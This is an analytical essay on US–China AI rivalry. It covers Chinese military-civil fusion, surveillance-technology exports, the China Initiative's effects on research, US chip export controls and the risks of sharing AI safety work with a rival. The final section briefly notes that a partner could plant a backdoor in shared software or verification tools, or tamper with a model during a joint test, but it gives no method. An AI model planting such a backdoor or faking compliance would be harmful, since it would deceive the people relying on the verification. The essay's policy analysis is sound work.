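The first premise is true but weaker than it looks. In 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and the plan called for military-civil fusion as well as for new industries. Official texts also link AI to national power. One that Qiao-Franco and van Beek quote calls the AI-driven digital revolution "a major historical opportunity for the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". (Rejuvenation is the Party's term for restoring China's wealth and strength under its leadership.)

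But the 2017 plan did not specify how to reach its goals, and a goal as broad as national strength is compatible with almost anything a company does. If Alibaba publishes a model's weights, it gains influence for China abroad, and if it withholds them, it protects a Chinese advantage. An analyst who counts either choice as evidence of a single strategy cannot use Alibaba's choice to test whether one exists.

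Some solid evidence supports the second premise. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with three or more Party members, including private companies, and Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate these organisations. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, concluded that the law would give the Chinese government access to any user information a Chinese company could reach.

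*Code War* also recounts the history of VNET, a private company that runs Microsoft's cloud service in China. New rules restricted foreign ownership of telecommunications businesses in 2016 and again in 2021, and VNET restructured each time to comply. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration gained the power to review such companies on national security grounds, without having to define those grounds in advance. The case is good evidence that the state can change the terms on which a company operates, but it includes no instance of officials taking Microsoft's technology or telling VNET what to build.

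The Chinese state is probably better at stopping companies than at steering them. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Getting many ministries, provinces and companies to pursue the same goal for years is much harder. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied energy decisions, including those on offshore oil and the Three Gorges dam. They found authority divided among ministries and provinces that could not give one another orders, so projects needed long bargaining even when the top leaders wanted them.

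That research is old, and Xi has since concentrated power, but AI policy still shows much of the same pattern. The State Council promised a draft AI law in both its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, but more pressing economic problems took priority. Local governments offer AI companies tax relief and cheap land, and companies in 17 pilot zones can bypass some regulations that apply elsewhere. Ministries disagree about how tightly to control the industry, as described earlier. According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, neither Xi nor the Party seems to intervene directly in the details of AI policy, and references to Xi's ideas in policy documents mostly signal conformity.

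Their evidence concerns civilian regulation, so it doesn't rule out much tighter direction of military or intelligence work. The State Council also has a leading group for science policy that brings together the Party, the military and the ministries. This suggests that the leaders could order such work, but establishing the third premise would require evidence that they did. Contract records show that many private companies sell to the PLA, but they may do so for the same commercial reasons they sell to other customers.

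Outsiders may find the third premise more convincing than they should. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that governments tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. Officials know about the quarrels and accidents behind their own government's decisions, but they usually see only the results of a rival's decisions. For example, if a Chinese province invests in a drone maker, a start-up releases a model and a diplomat offers training in Africa, all in one month, a foreign observer may mistake three unconnected decisions for one campaign.

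Jervis described a common error, but his argument cannot show how centralised China is. Some governments do coordinate their activities, and a government may also find it convenient to blame a subordinate for something it ordered. His work does imply that several activities fitting a plan is not enough evidence that someone planned them.

### Surveillance exports as a test case

Chinese companies sell foreign governments systems that link cameras, face recognition and police databases to a command centre. If Chinese leaders direct companies towards a political goal abroad, these sales should show signs of it, because the technology helps governments stay in power and a Chinese state bank has financed at least one large sale. Testimony from CNAS (2023) attributes the spread of what it calls China's model of digital authoritarianism partly to the Communist Party actively promoting it. Alternatively,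 buyers may want the systems for their own reasons and find the Chinese offer attractive.

Greitens led a team that searched company, government and media reports in four languages to see who had bought Chinese surveillance platforms. The team found them in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. It counted only systems that combined and analysed data for the police, so buying Chinese cameras alone did not qualify. Other think tanks had counted between 18 and 52 countries, while Huawei claimed to serve more than 700 cities in over 100 countries and regions. Greitens thought the true number lay between the think tanks' counts and Huawei's claim, since Huawei had a commercial reason to exaggerate.

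Her data supported both explanations. Countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt the platforms, but so were countries with high crime rates. A country's level of democracy made little difference. Adopters included France and Germany as well as Laos and Saudi Arabia.

One Philippine project shows how the two motives can combine. During Xi's state visit in November 2018, the Philippine interior department agreed with Huawei and a Chinese construction company on a network of 12,000 cameras. A Chinese state bank was to lend 19.11 billion of the 20.31 billion pesos it would cost, or 94 per cent. Philippine officials wanted to cut crime by 15 per cent and speed up emergency responses, while some legislators objected on grounds of privacy and cybersecurity. Chinese money made the project possible, but the Philippine government had its own reason to want it. (The American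 company IBM also had smart-city projects in the country.)

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that political systems mattered more. They collected 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, mainly from company announcements and news reports. Chinese companies were the sellers in 250 and American companies in 215. They then concentrated on the 100 largest economies.

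| Average number of deals per importing country | Chinese sellers | American sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

These averages could reflect wealth, distance or general trade ties. Beraja and colleagues therefore controlled for income and distance, and compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics. Relative to those technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. For the United States, the difference was close to zero. The Chinese estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 42 points.

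This does not necessarily contradict Greitens, because Greitens looked at whether a country had adopted a Chinese platform at all, while Beraja and colleagues measured whether China's sales leaned towards certain governments more than its other technology exports did.

A lean towards autocracies in Chinese AI deals could reflect a Chinese plan or demand from the autocrats. The timing suggests that governments facing unrest sought the deals. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in political unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage-point higher chance of a Chinese deal in the same year. There was no such increase in the years before or after, in mature democracies, or in deals with American sellers. However, the measure of unrest is broad, since it counts news reports of demands, disapproval and investigations as well as protests and violence.

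Chinese aid did not explain the pattern either, because recipients of aid were no more likely than others to buy. Beraja and colleagues could not test whether Beijing quietly subsidises sales to particular governments, which matters for judging the single-intent view. They also counted deals but did not measure the size of most of them, because they had prices for only about 5 per cent.

They do explain how the Chinese state could shape these exports without planning them. Police forces in China bought surveillance systems, partly to suppress unrest, and gave the suppliers access to government data to train their software. Earlier research by members of the same team found that companies with such contracts became more likely to export. Domestic repression helped to create an export industry, and foreign governments that also worried about unrest then found its products useful.

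The systems can do harm whatever the sellers intended. Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, estimated the effects of Huawei's technology transfers using synthetic controls, which compare each recipient with a weighted combination of similar countries that received nothing. In autocracies, the transfers helped governments carry out digital repression. They found no effect in democracies, where privacy laws, courts and civil society offer some protection. In their related study of Africa, which has the same title, autocracies accounted for 81 per cent of Huawei's transfers to the continent. That figure should be compared with the share of potential customers that were autocratic, since a company with no political preferences would also sell mostly to autocracies if they made up most of its market.

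Beraja and colleagues found that elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. They do not claim that the purchases caused the decline, since a government that is becoming more repressive might both buy surveillance AI and undermine elections. Their estimates for purchases from American companies are about as large, but too imprecise to rule out no relationship. American companies sold less of this technology to autocracies, but there is no good evidence that their products were safer when the same governments used them.

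The best evidence of strategic direction is more recent. In *China, Regime Security, and Authoritarian Collaboration*, Greitens (2025) reported that the strongest predictor of receiving Chinese surveillance technology was whether a country had a strategic partnership with China, and at what level. Partnership could explain the sales, but a history of trade could also explain both. Greitens thinks Beijing exports tools of control where this helps to protect the Party's own rule, but she does not expect it to impose a single authoritarian model on other countries. She also thinks some buyers simply want less violent crime.

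There is reasonable evidence that the Chinese state favours sales to its partners and sometimes pays for them. There is little evidence that it plans to convert other countries to authoritarian rule, and what buyers wanted can explain much of the repression. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, similarly argues that China has an outsized influence on the spread of surveillance technology, but that governments that shut down the internet or prosecute people for their posts do so on their own initiative.

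### Intent, control and convertible capability

A defender of the single-intent view could accept all this and still argue, with good reason, that intent may not matter if a state can requisition civilian technology later. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the government to requisition civilian resources in an emergency. The PLA could therefore be using a company's data centre next year even if the company has never dealt with it, and the company's good intentions would be little comfort to a foreign government that had helped to build the centre.

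This is a serious argument, but a different one. People who write about China's AI policy often treat three claims as one, though each could be true without the others.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Policy it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| **Common intent:** leaders want commercial, diplomatic and military work to serve one goal | Internal orders that give companies foreign-policy tasks, or repeated loss-making sales to strategically useful countries | Examining an offer in one domain for its effects in the others |
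| **Common control:** leaders can make companies and officials serve that goal | Cases in which companies obeyed orders against their commercial interests, or suffered for refusing | Keeping suppliers' staff and remote access out of sensitive systems |
| **Convertible capability:** the military could use the technology, whatever anyone now intends | Tests of how quickly the military could adapt it, at what cost and with what gain | Controls on particular technologies, whoever makes them |

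*Code War* moves from the second claim to the first when it treats the Party's power over companies as part of a plan to militarise their products. The requisition argument depends on the third claim and on the state having enough control to carry out the requisition. It does not require a common intent.

Requisition is also possible in other countries. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders before those of other customers. If the possibility of requisition were enough to rule out cooperation, no government could safely cooperate with a capable rival on AI or most other matters.

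A more useful question is how much a particular exchange would add to what the rival's military could already take. A rough estimate is the chance that the military gets what is shared, multiplied by how much it would gain. Suppose that, on an invented scale, a shared form for reporting AI accidents would be worth 1 to the military and a shipment of advanced chips would be worth 100. Even if the military is certain to get the form, the expected gain is only 1, while a one-in-five chance of getting the chips gives an expected gain of 20. Powers of requisition raise the chance that the military gets what is shared, sometimes to certainty, but they do not make the form any more useful in a war.

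If China were as centralised as the single-intent view holds, a promise from Xi would bind every laboratory, and a safety agreement would be easier to enforce. A fragmented China is less likely to be carrying out a grand plan, but its diplomats may sign an agreement that another ministry or a company then ignores. People who doubt the single-intent view should therefore be careful about assuming that agreements with Beijing will work.

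### The same argument seen from Beijing

Chinese officials and scholars make a similar argument about the United States. In March 2023 Xi said Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. In a November 2022 paper, which Qiao-Franco and van Beek quote, China's foreign ministry opposed "exclusive blocs that maliciously obstruct the technological development of other countries". Chinese scholars complain that the West stigmatises China, and many recommend looking for partners in the Global South instead.

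A Chinese analyst could easily find American evidence for the same premises. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had "Winning the Race" in its title, could be cited as evidence of a common goal. It combined exports of American AI to allies with tighter controls on chips for rivals and faster adoption by the armed forces. The analyst could cite the Defense Production Act, or the Commerce Department's order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for 18 days, as evidence that the government can direct companies. Laboratories that sell chatbots to the public also hold contracts with the Pentagon. The analyst could therefore see chip controls, AI exports and military AI as parts of one containment plan.

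The plan looks less coherent in detail. The American government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, agreed that summer to allow them again, and in December approved sales of the more powerful H200. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, while many officials and members of Congress wanted to keep its chips out. Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's demands and then sued. A Chinese official who read each change as part of a single strategy would be making the mistake Jervis described.

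Common control is a weaker claim about the United States than about China, because American companies can take the government to court and sometimes win. Convertible capability is at least as strong a claim, since American laboratories have some of the most capable models and already supply them to the military. Some American policies also aim to hold China back. The chip controls are meant to slow China's progress in advanced AI, and they are not harmless just because other parts of the government have different aims.

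China's leaders are also suspicious, Greitens writes, because they see the United States as a threat to the Party's hold on power as well as a military threat. An American offer of AI tools or training to a third country may therefore look political to them even if its designers were thinking about exports. Chinese and American suspicions can reinforce each other. China courts developing countries partly because its leaders feel excluded by the West, and Americans may then see this as further proof of a Chinese plan.

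### Whether the competition is an arms race

People who hold the single-intent view often describe AI as an arms race, which makes civilian progress look like preparation for war. The language of competition is widespread. When CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four common ways of framing AI, competition was the most frequent.

Heather Roff, then at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2019 that the arms-race frame is both inaccurate and dangerous. *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (Mecklin, 2019) quotes her main objection that countries are competing in research, adoption and deployment across whole economies. Governments that treat this competition as a military contest may adopt policies that worsen their rivalry and make conflict more likely.

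Paul Scharre of CNAS agreed in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires rival states' military spending to grow abnormally fast, at more than 10 per cent a year instead of the usual 4 or 5. In 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI-related research and development, or 0.7 per cent of its budget, so even doubling that amount would have increased total defence spending by less than 1 per cent. Scharre later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI's share of the budget was roughly 1 per cent, and he described the rivalry as an "adoption competition".

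Such figures depend heavily on what counts as AI. *Code War* puts the Pentagon's AI spending in the same year at between $800 million and $1.3 billion, and concludes that China devoted about ten times as large a share of its defence budget to AI. With Scharre's figure for the United States, the Chinese share of 1.2 per cent would be less than twice the American one. (Neither ratio is very reliable, because the estimates use different methods.)

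Roff's argument also has a weakness, because if civilian AI is easy to convert to military use, military budgets leave out most of what an army could use in a war. A government might then reasonably worry about a rival's commercial data centres. Chris Demchak, a cyberspace scholar whom Mecklin also quotes, agrees that there is no new arms race. She sees AI as accelerating an existing competition between China and the United States, and thinks China's rise could disrupt the global order because most cyber tools are dual use.

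Scharre replies that competition can be dangerous without being an arms race. He calls this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Even if neither side wants a war, a military that automates its decisions to react faster may push its rival to do the same, leaving people on both sides with less control over the fighting.

Fear of falling behind can also lead armed forces to skip safety tests. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The pressure came from funding deadlines, not from a race against a rival. A military that believed it was in a race would have one more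 reason to cut tests, even if the belief were wrong.

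## What happened when policy did not separate the domains

A government that treats all of a rival's AI work as military will tend to block work that would not have helped the rival's military, while one that accepts every civilian label will let through work that does. Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. Among the 2,000 imaginary firms, for example, a stricter test flagged fewer innocent companies but missed more suppliers.

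American policy towards China provides evidence on both errors. The evidence on needless restrictions is much better, because publication databases reveal lost research but usually not lost secrets.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage, which Attorney General Jeff Sessions said was increasing rapidly. The programme covered universities and research institutions as well as defence and intelligence targets.

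The department never clearly defined what made a case part of the Initiative, so journalists made their own count. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, 2021) found 77 cases with 148 defendants, 40 of whom had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. Many of the others had never faced a court, often because they were outside the United States. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the rest concerned researchers accused of taking US federal money without disclosing Chinese posts or income.

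Prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists under the China Initiative, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. They accused Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, of hiding Chinese ties from the Energy Department. They dropped the case in January 2022 after Energy Department officials said he had not been required to report those ties. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. The Justice Department ended the Initiative on 23 February 2022 and broadened its strategy to include threats from other countries.

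Thorp wrote in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that the Initiative had found very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China early. That criticism is fair to the university cases but less fair to the whole programme, which also convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation.

Two studies measured what happened to researchers. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined a separate campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research. The campaign began in August 2018, when the NIH asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign money. By July 2021 the disclosed investigations involved at least 214 scientists, and 90 per cent of the cases concerned China.

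The sample had 35,140 US life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and a comparison group of 78,086 who had published only with partners in other foreign countries. Yearly citations in the biomedical database PubMed fell for both groups between 2015–18 and 2019–21, because recent papers have had less time to collect citations. They fell by 58 per cent in the comparison group and by 63 per cent among the scientists with Chinese partners, which left the latter with about a tenth fewer citations than if they had followed the comparison group's trend. After adjusting for earlier productivity and other differences, Jia and colleagues estimated the shortfall at 10.1 per cent. The number of papers fell by only 2.1 per cent.

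*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024) compared researchers in China who had worked a lot with Americans and not with Europeans to others who had done the opposite. Relative to the second group, the first group's citations fell by 13 per cent after 2018, and its papers in top journals by about 12 per cent. Across Chinese papers generally, the share of American co-authors rose until 2018 and then dropped sharply, while the European share kept growing.

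The American decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, so the pandemic can't explain its start. The European comparison also controls for anything that affected Chinese researchers regardless of who their partners were, such as lockdowns in China or a better supply of Chinese co-authors. It can't separate the effect of the China Initiative from the effects of the NIH investigations or other American measures of those years. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge this and treat all the restrictions of 2018 as one shock.

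Citations also measure scientific quality imperfectly. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found that scientists in China had sharply reduced their citations of American work, while Americans cited Chinese work as before. Some of the loss that Jia and colleagues measured may therefore reflect fewer citations from China, not a decline in the quality of American papers. Some collaborations also survived. Jenny Lee of the University of Arizona found that US scientists kept working with Chinese colleagues by using other funding, open data and multinational teams, according to the South China Morning Post's *US scientists keep ties with Chinese peers despite crackdown*.

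There is still good evidence that the American crackdown as a whole damaged research, much of it with no obvious military use. Fear seems to have been one reason. In a survey of 1,949 scientists at leading US universities, cited by Aghion and colleagues, 16 per cent of those who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early, most often to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the Initiative. But none of these studies estimates how much espionage the crackdown deterred or looks at AI research separately.

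### Partnerships and investments that reached the military

Policy also allowed harmful exchanges. In *Picking Flowers, Making Honey*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Alex Joske (2018) found that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 military scientists and engineers to study or work abroad since 2007. Some hid their affiliations. Staff of the PLA's missile-force engineering university, for example, claimed to work at the "Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology", which existed only on paper. A search of the visitors' earlier publications in Chinese, the kind of public source Joske used, could have exposed many of them.

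Other partners worked openly, and anyone who had looked up their names would have noticed the problem. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing had written three AI papers with researchers from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the PLA and had been on the Entity List since 2015. Georgia Tech ran a joint institute in Shenzhen with Tianjin University, which the Commerce Department added to the same list in December 2020. Georgia Tech did not announce its withdrawal until September 2024, under pressure from Congress.

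Two House committees reported in *CCP on the Quad* (2024) that Pentagon-funded research had produced about 8,800 papers with Chinese co-authors. More than 2,000 of these had co-authors at institutions tied to China's defence research and industry. The figures show how weak the screening was, but they are weak evidence of how much the PLA gained, since anyone could read the papers. Any gain beyond the published results would have come from what the co-authors learned by working together, such as which approaches had failed.

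Investments are harder to screen because companies change. The Chinese arm of the American venture firm Sequoia was an early backer of 4Paradigm, which sold machine-learning software to banks. CSET's 2021 study of PLA contracts later found that 4Paradigm had a contract for software to help battalion and company commanders make decisions. An investor who checked the company only at the time of the first investment would have found a civilian start-up, but one who checked again every year might have found the contract and could then have refused to invest more.

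American rules on outbound investment, in force since January 2025, try to deal with this by combining two tests. They ban Americans from investing in Chinese AI systems intended for military use and in any trained with more than 10^25 computational operations, whatever their purpose. The second test is meant to cover very capable models whose later use nobody can predict.

A list of names is therefore an easy way to catch declared military institutions. It is less effective at catching false affiliations and later contracts, and it misses places like East China Normal University, which did military work despite its low risk rating. Even so, checking existing lists could have prevented most of the failures above without a ban on working with Chinese scientists.

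### Chip export controls

Chips are the disputed case, because the American government justifies its export controls partly by military use but applies them to commercial firms. The rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The Bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, strengthened the rule in October 2023 and called such chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly.

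Lawyers who advise companies on these rules describe a wider aim. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the 2024 changes as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the full series of controls as limiting the computing power Chinese companies can get for military and civilian frontier models.

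The policy tightened unevenly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. Nvidia, which sells such chips, said the rule would do nothing for US security, as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and Chinese companies could keep renting Nvidia chips in other countries, especially Malaysia.

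The rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to end this. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also require a licence, because the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt in those five countries if the sellers file monthly reports.

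The rationale in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is that enough computing power can train models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities", with examples including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. This is the convertible-capability argument from the previous section, and it applies even if the customer has no military purpose. The rule does exempt commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users, because they pose less of a threat.

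Beijing objected the next day, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of U.S. law outside U.S. territory, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the United States had stretched the concept of national security and interfered in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and it threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

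The complaint about other countries' trade is accurate, because a Malaysian data centre now needs American permission to serve a large Chinese customer. The merit of the complaint about national security depends on how much the rule holds back the PLA. Chinese suspicion is easy to understand because the United States benefits commercially. Investors have put more than $30 billion into data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours, many of them built for Chinese clients, and American companies may now get that capacity more cheaply.

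### What the chip controls have achieved

The best figures on evasion come from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which estimated that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power and smuggling about 22 per cent, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. If these estimates are right, China got nearly half of its AI computing power by getting around the controls, about half of that legally, through remote access. The estimates also suggest that Chinese companies found domestic chips a poor substitute, since they went to such trouble to use American ones.

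It is much harder to say how much the controls slowed Chinese AI. Researchers in both countries put the American lead at roughly six months, but we don't know how large it would have been without the controls. Critiques such as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* point out that DeepSeek built strong models anyway. The controls therefore did not stop Chinese companies, but they may still have slowed them.

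Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* contains some evidence for each side. One analyst told the newspaper that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last quite some time, and that China still lacked the most advanced chipmaking machines. A state-run newspaper has little reason to exaggerate China's weaknesses, which makes the admission more credible. Another analyst said that a long halt in Nvidia's shipments could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Both may be right, since the controls could hurt Chinese companies now and help their domestic suppliers later.

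All of this evidence concerns commercial models. There seems to be no published measurement of the controls' effect on the PLA, which is a serious gap in the evidence for a policy with a military justification. The effect is probably indirect, because the PLA can run an existing model on far fewer chips than it takes to train a new one. If the controls lead Chinese laboratories to release weaker models, the PLA will have weaker models to download.

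This indirect effect also supports a broad rule, because a ban that covered only chip sales to military buyers would leave the PLA free to use any model Alibaba or DeepSeek trained and published. But the PLA can use American models too, so slowing Chinese laboratories only partly solves the problem.

Supporters of a broad rule also argue that nobody can reliably check how a customer uses its chips. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, run shops and video services but also build advanced models. In 2025 the United States had only eight export-control officers to cover the whole world. According to an indictment, one of them visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia that December to verify some Nvidia-powered servers and saw dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. Prosecutors say the buyer spent at least $510 million on servers that it then shipped to China.

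The new rule places more of the burden on sellers. If a data centre cannot or will not explain who its customers are, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before selling, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Ownership is easier to check than use, which is a practical reason to base the rule on the location of a customer's headquarters. Basing it on headquarters also means that a Chinese company with no military ties falls under the same rule as one that has them.

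The Cairo Review disputes the military justification. It argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian, with little or no connection to the military, and that no military-linked company would put sensitive data on a foreign cloud service. The point about sensitive data is plausible, but a company could still train a general model abroad on public text, copy the finished weights to China and let the PLA add its secret data there. The House committees would also dispute how civilian the developers are.

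The article is more persuasive about costs. China answered earlier controls by restricting critical minerals and rare earths, which hurt manufacturers that had nothing to do with AI. The article also estimates that disruption to the chip industry has cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but this is less useful because it doesn't show how it calculated the figure.

### When a broad rule beats a narrow one

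Policymakers can compare their options by expected loss. Suppose a fraction *p* of requests to buy or collaborate would help the rival's military. Allowing one of these does harm *H*, and refusing a harmless one loses a benefit *C*. A broad rule refuses every request, so its average loss per request is (1 − *p*)*C*.

A narrow rule checks each request. The check stops a fraction *d* of the harmful ones in time and wrongly refuses a fraction *f* of the harmless ones. The average cost is then *p*(1 − *d*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*fC*, and the broad rule is better when

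*H*/*C* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *d*)].

The table shows how large *H*/*C* has to be if the check wrongly refuses 10 per cent of harmless requests. The numbers are invented.

| Share of requests that would help the military | Harmful requests stopped in time | A broad rule is better if a harmful permission costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 86 needless restrictions |
| 5% | 20% | 21 needless restrictions |
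| 50% | 80% | 4.5 needless restrictions |
| 50% | 20% | 1.1 needless restrictions |

The speed of diversion matters because inspectors may discover a harmful deal only after the military has benefited from it. If they eventually discover 80 per cent of harmful deals, but the military has already benefited from three-quarters of those, they have stopped only 20 per cent of all harmful deals in time.

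Ordinary university research is closest to the first row. Few projects are likely to help an army much, public lists identify many of the risky partners, and the studies of the 2018 crackdown show that needless restrictions do considerable harm. A broad rule would make sense only if the occasional harmful project did enormous damage. For a partnership with the PLA's own university, *p* is close to 1 and there is little need for further checks.

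Large amounts of computing power are closer to the bottom of the table, though nobody knows the values well. Checks on use have been poor, and a company can copy a finished model out of a data centre long before an inspector arrives. The threshold of about 750 chips also exempts small customers, which limits needless restrictions. But an American estimate of *C* may leave out the costs to Malaysia or Brazil.

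A broad rule can also make checking harder. A data centre's owner knows its customers and can cut them off, but it cannot do so once the chips are in China. Some in the industry expect smaller operators that have lost their Chinese clients to smuggle their chips to China instead. The United States plans to have 20 export-control officers by the end of 2026 and perhaps 65 a year later, if Congress funds them. The rule already allows case-by-case review, so better inspections could let the Bureau approve more civilian customers without changing the rule.

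## Which technical safety work can be shared with a rival

The danger of sharing safety research with a rival depends mostly on what the partners would work on. Partner lists and chip licences are therefore less help here, because they settle only who may take part in an exchange. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on AI safety. Since 2017, American researchers have written more AI safety papers with co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

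### Four risks and four areas of work

Universities and companies usually check a foreign partner's identity and military links, and whether the subject falls under export controls. Bucknall and colleagues found that few of these checks deal with the details of a particular technology, so they proposed four risks to look for in AI safety work.

Technical safety work shared with a rival may advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It may help the rival more than the country sharing it, which matters most to a country in the lead. It may expose sensitive information about things other than AI. For example, researchers need to know where a power grid is weak to estimate what an AI-driven cyberattack would do to it. Sharing the work may also let the rival do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in software that both sides use.

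They then rated four areas of safety work. Verification covers methods for checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power went into training one. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure is the computers and software that safety researchers use. Evaluation is testing what models can do and how safely they behave.

| | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more than oneself | Exposes sensitive information | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
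|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluation** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the most suitable work to share with a rival because writing them means recording what all sides already know. The writers do not need to work with an AI system or reveal a secret. For instance, two countries could agree on how a laboratory should guard its model weights without either describing its own security measures. The remaining danger is political, since governments and companies often push for technical standards that favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues give a Chinese example, though they regard such misuse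 as the exception.

Verification does nearly as well because it only confirms or refutes an existing claim. If a developer claims to have trained a model on a certain dataset, a verifier checks whether that is true, whereas an evaluator might try to find out everything about the training data. The partners can agree in advance which claims to check, so neither learns much that would improve its models. One exception is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification and can uncover properties the developer did not know about. The other two ratings are higher because some methods require detailed knowledge of chips, inspectors may notice a data centre's security measures, and a partner could plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance.

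Infrastructure gets the worst ratings because it is useful for almost anything. A rival could use a computing cluster built for safety experiments to develop harmful systems, and connecting the cluster to existing national facilities may reveal how those facilities work. The risk ratings for capabilities are lower because so much AI infrastructure already exists and partners may notice if one misuses a shared cluster. Software for running tests is much safer to share. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, for example, reveal little about either country's facilities.

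Evaluation measures a model without improving it, so its direct effect on capabilities is small. But writing a good test requires sensitive knowledge. For example, testers have to know which steps in building a biological weapon are difficult before they can find out whether a model would help someone build one. A rival with access to the model during a joint test could also tamper with it, although its partner would probably notice.

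These ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues write "we judge" and do not define how much risk counts as minimal or moderate. They do not claim that their list of risks is complete or that governments should avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluation. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and Chinese experts might rate the risks differently. A country that is behind in AI has less to lose from shared research but more reason to fear inspectors, who might discover how far behind it is.

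The four areas are also broad. A test for biased answers probably reveals less than a verification device that depends on a chip's design, even though evaluation is rated riskier overall than verification. The paper does not assess benefits, so some of the safest work in the table may also achieve the least. The four risks are therefore more useful for examining a particular project than for choosing an area.

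### How safety research makes models more capable

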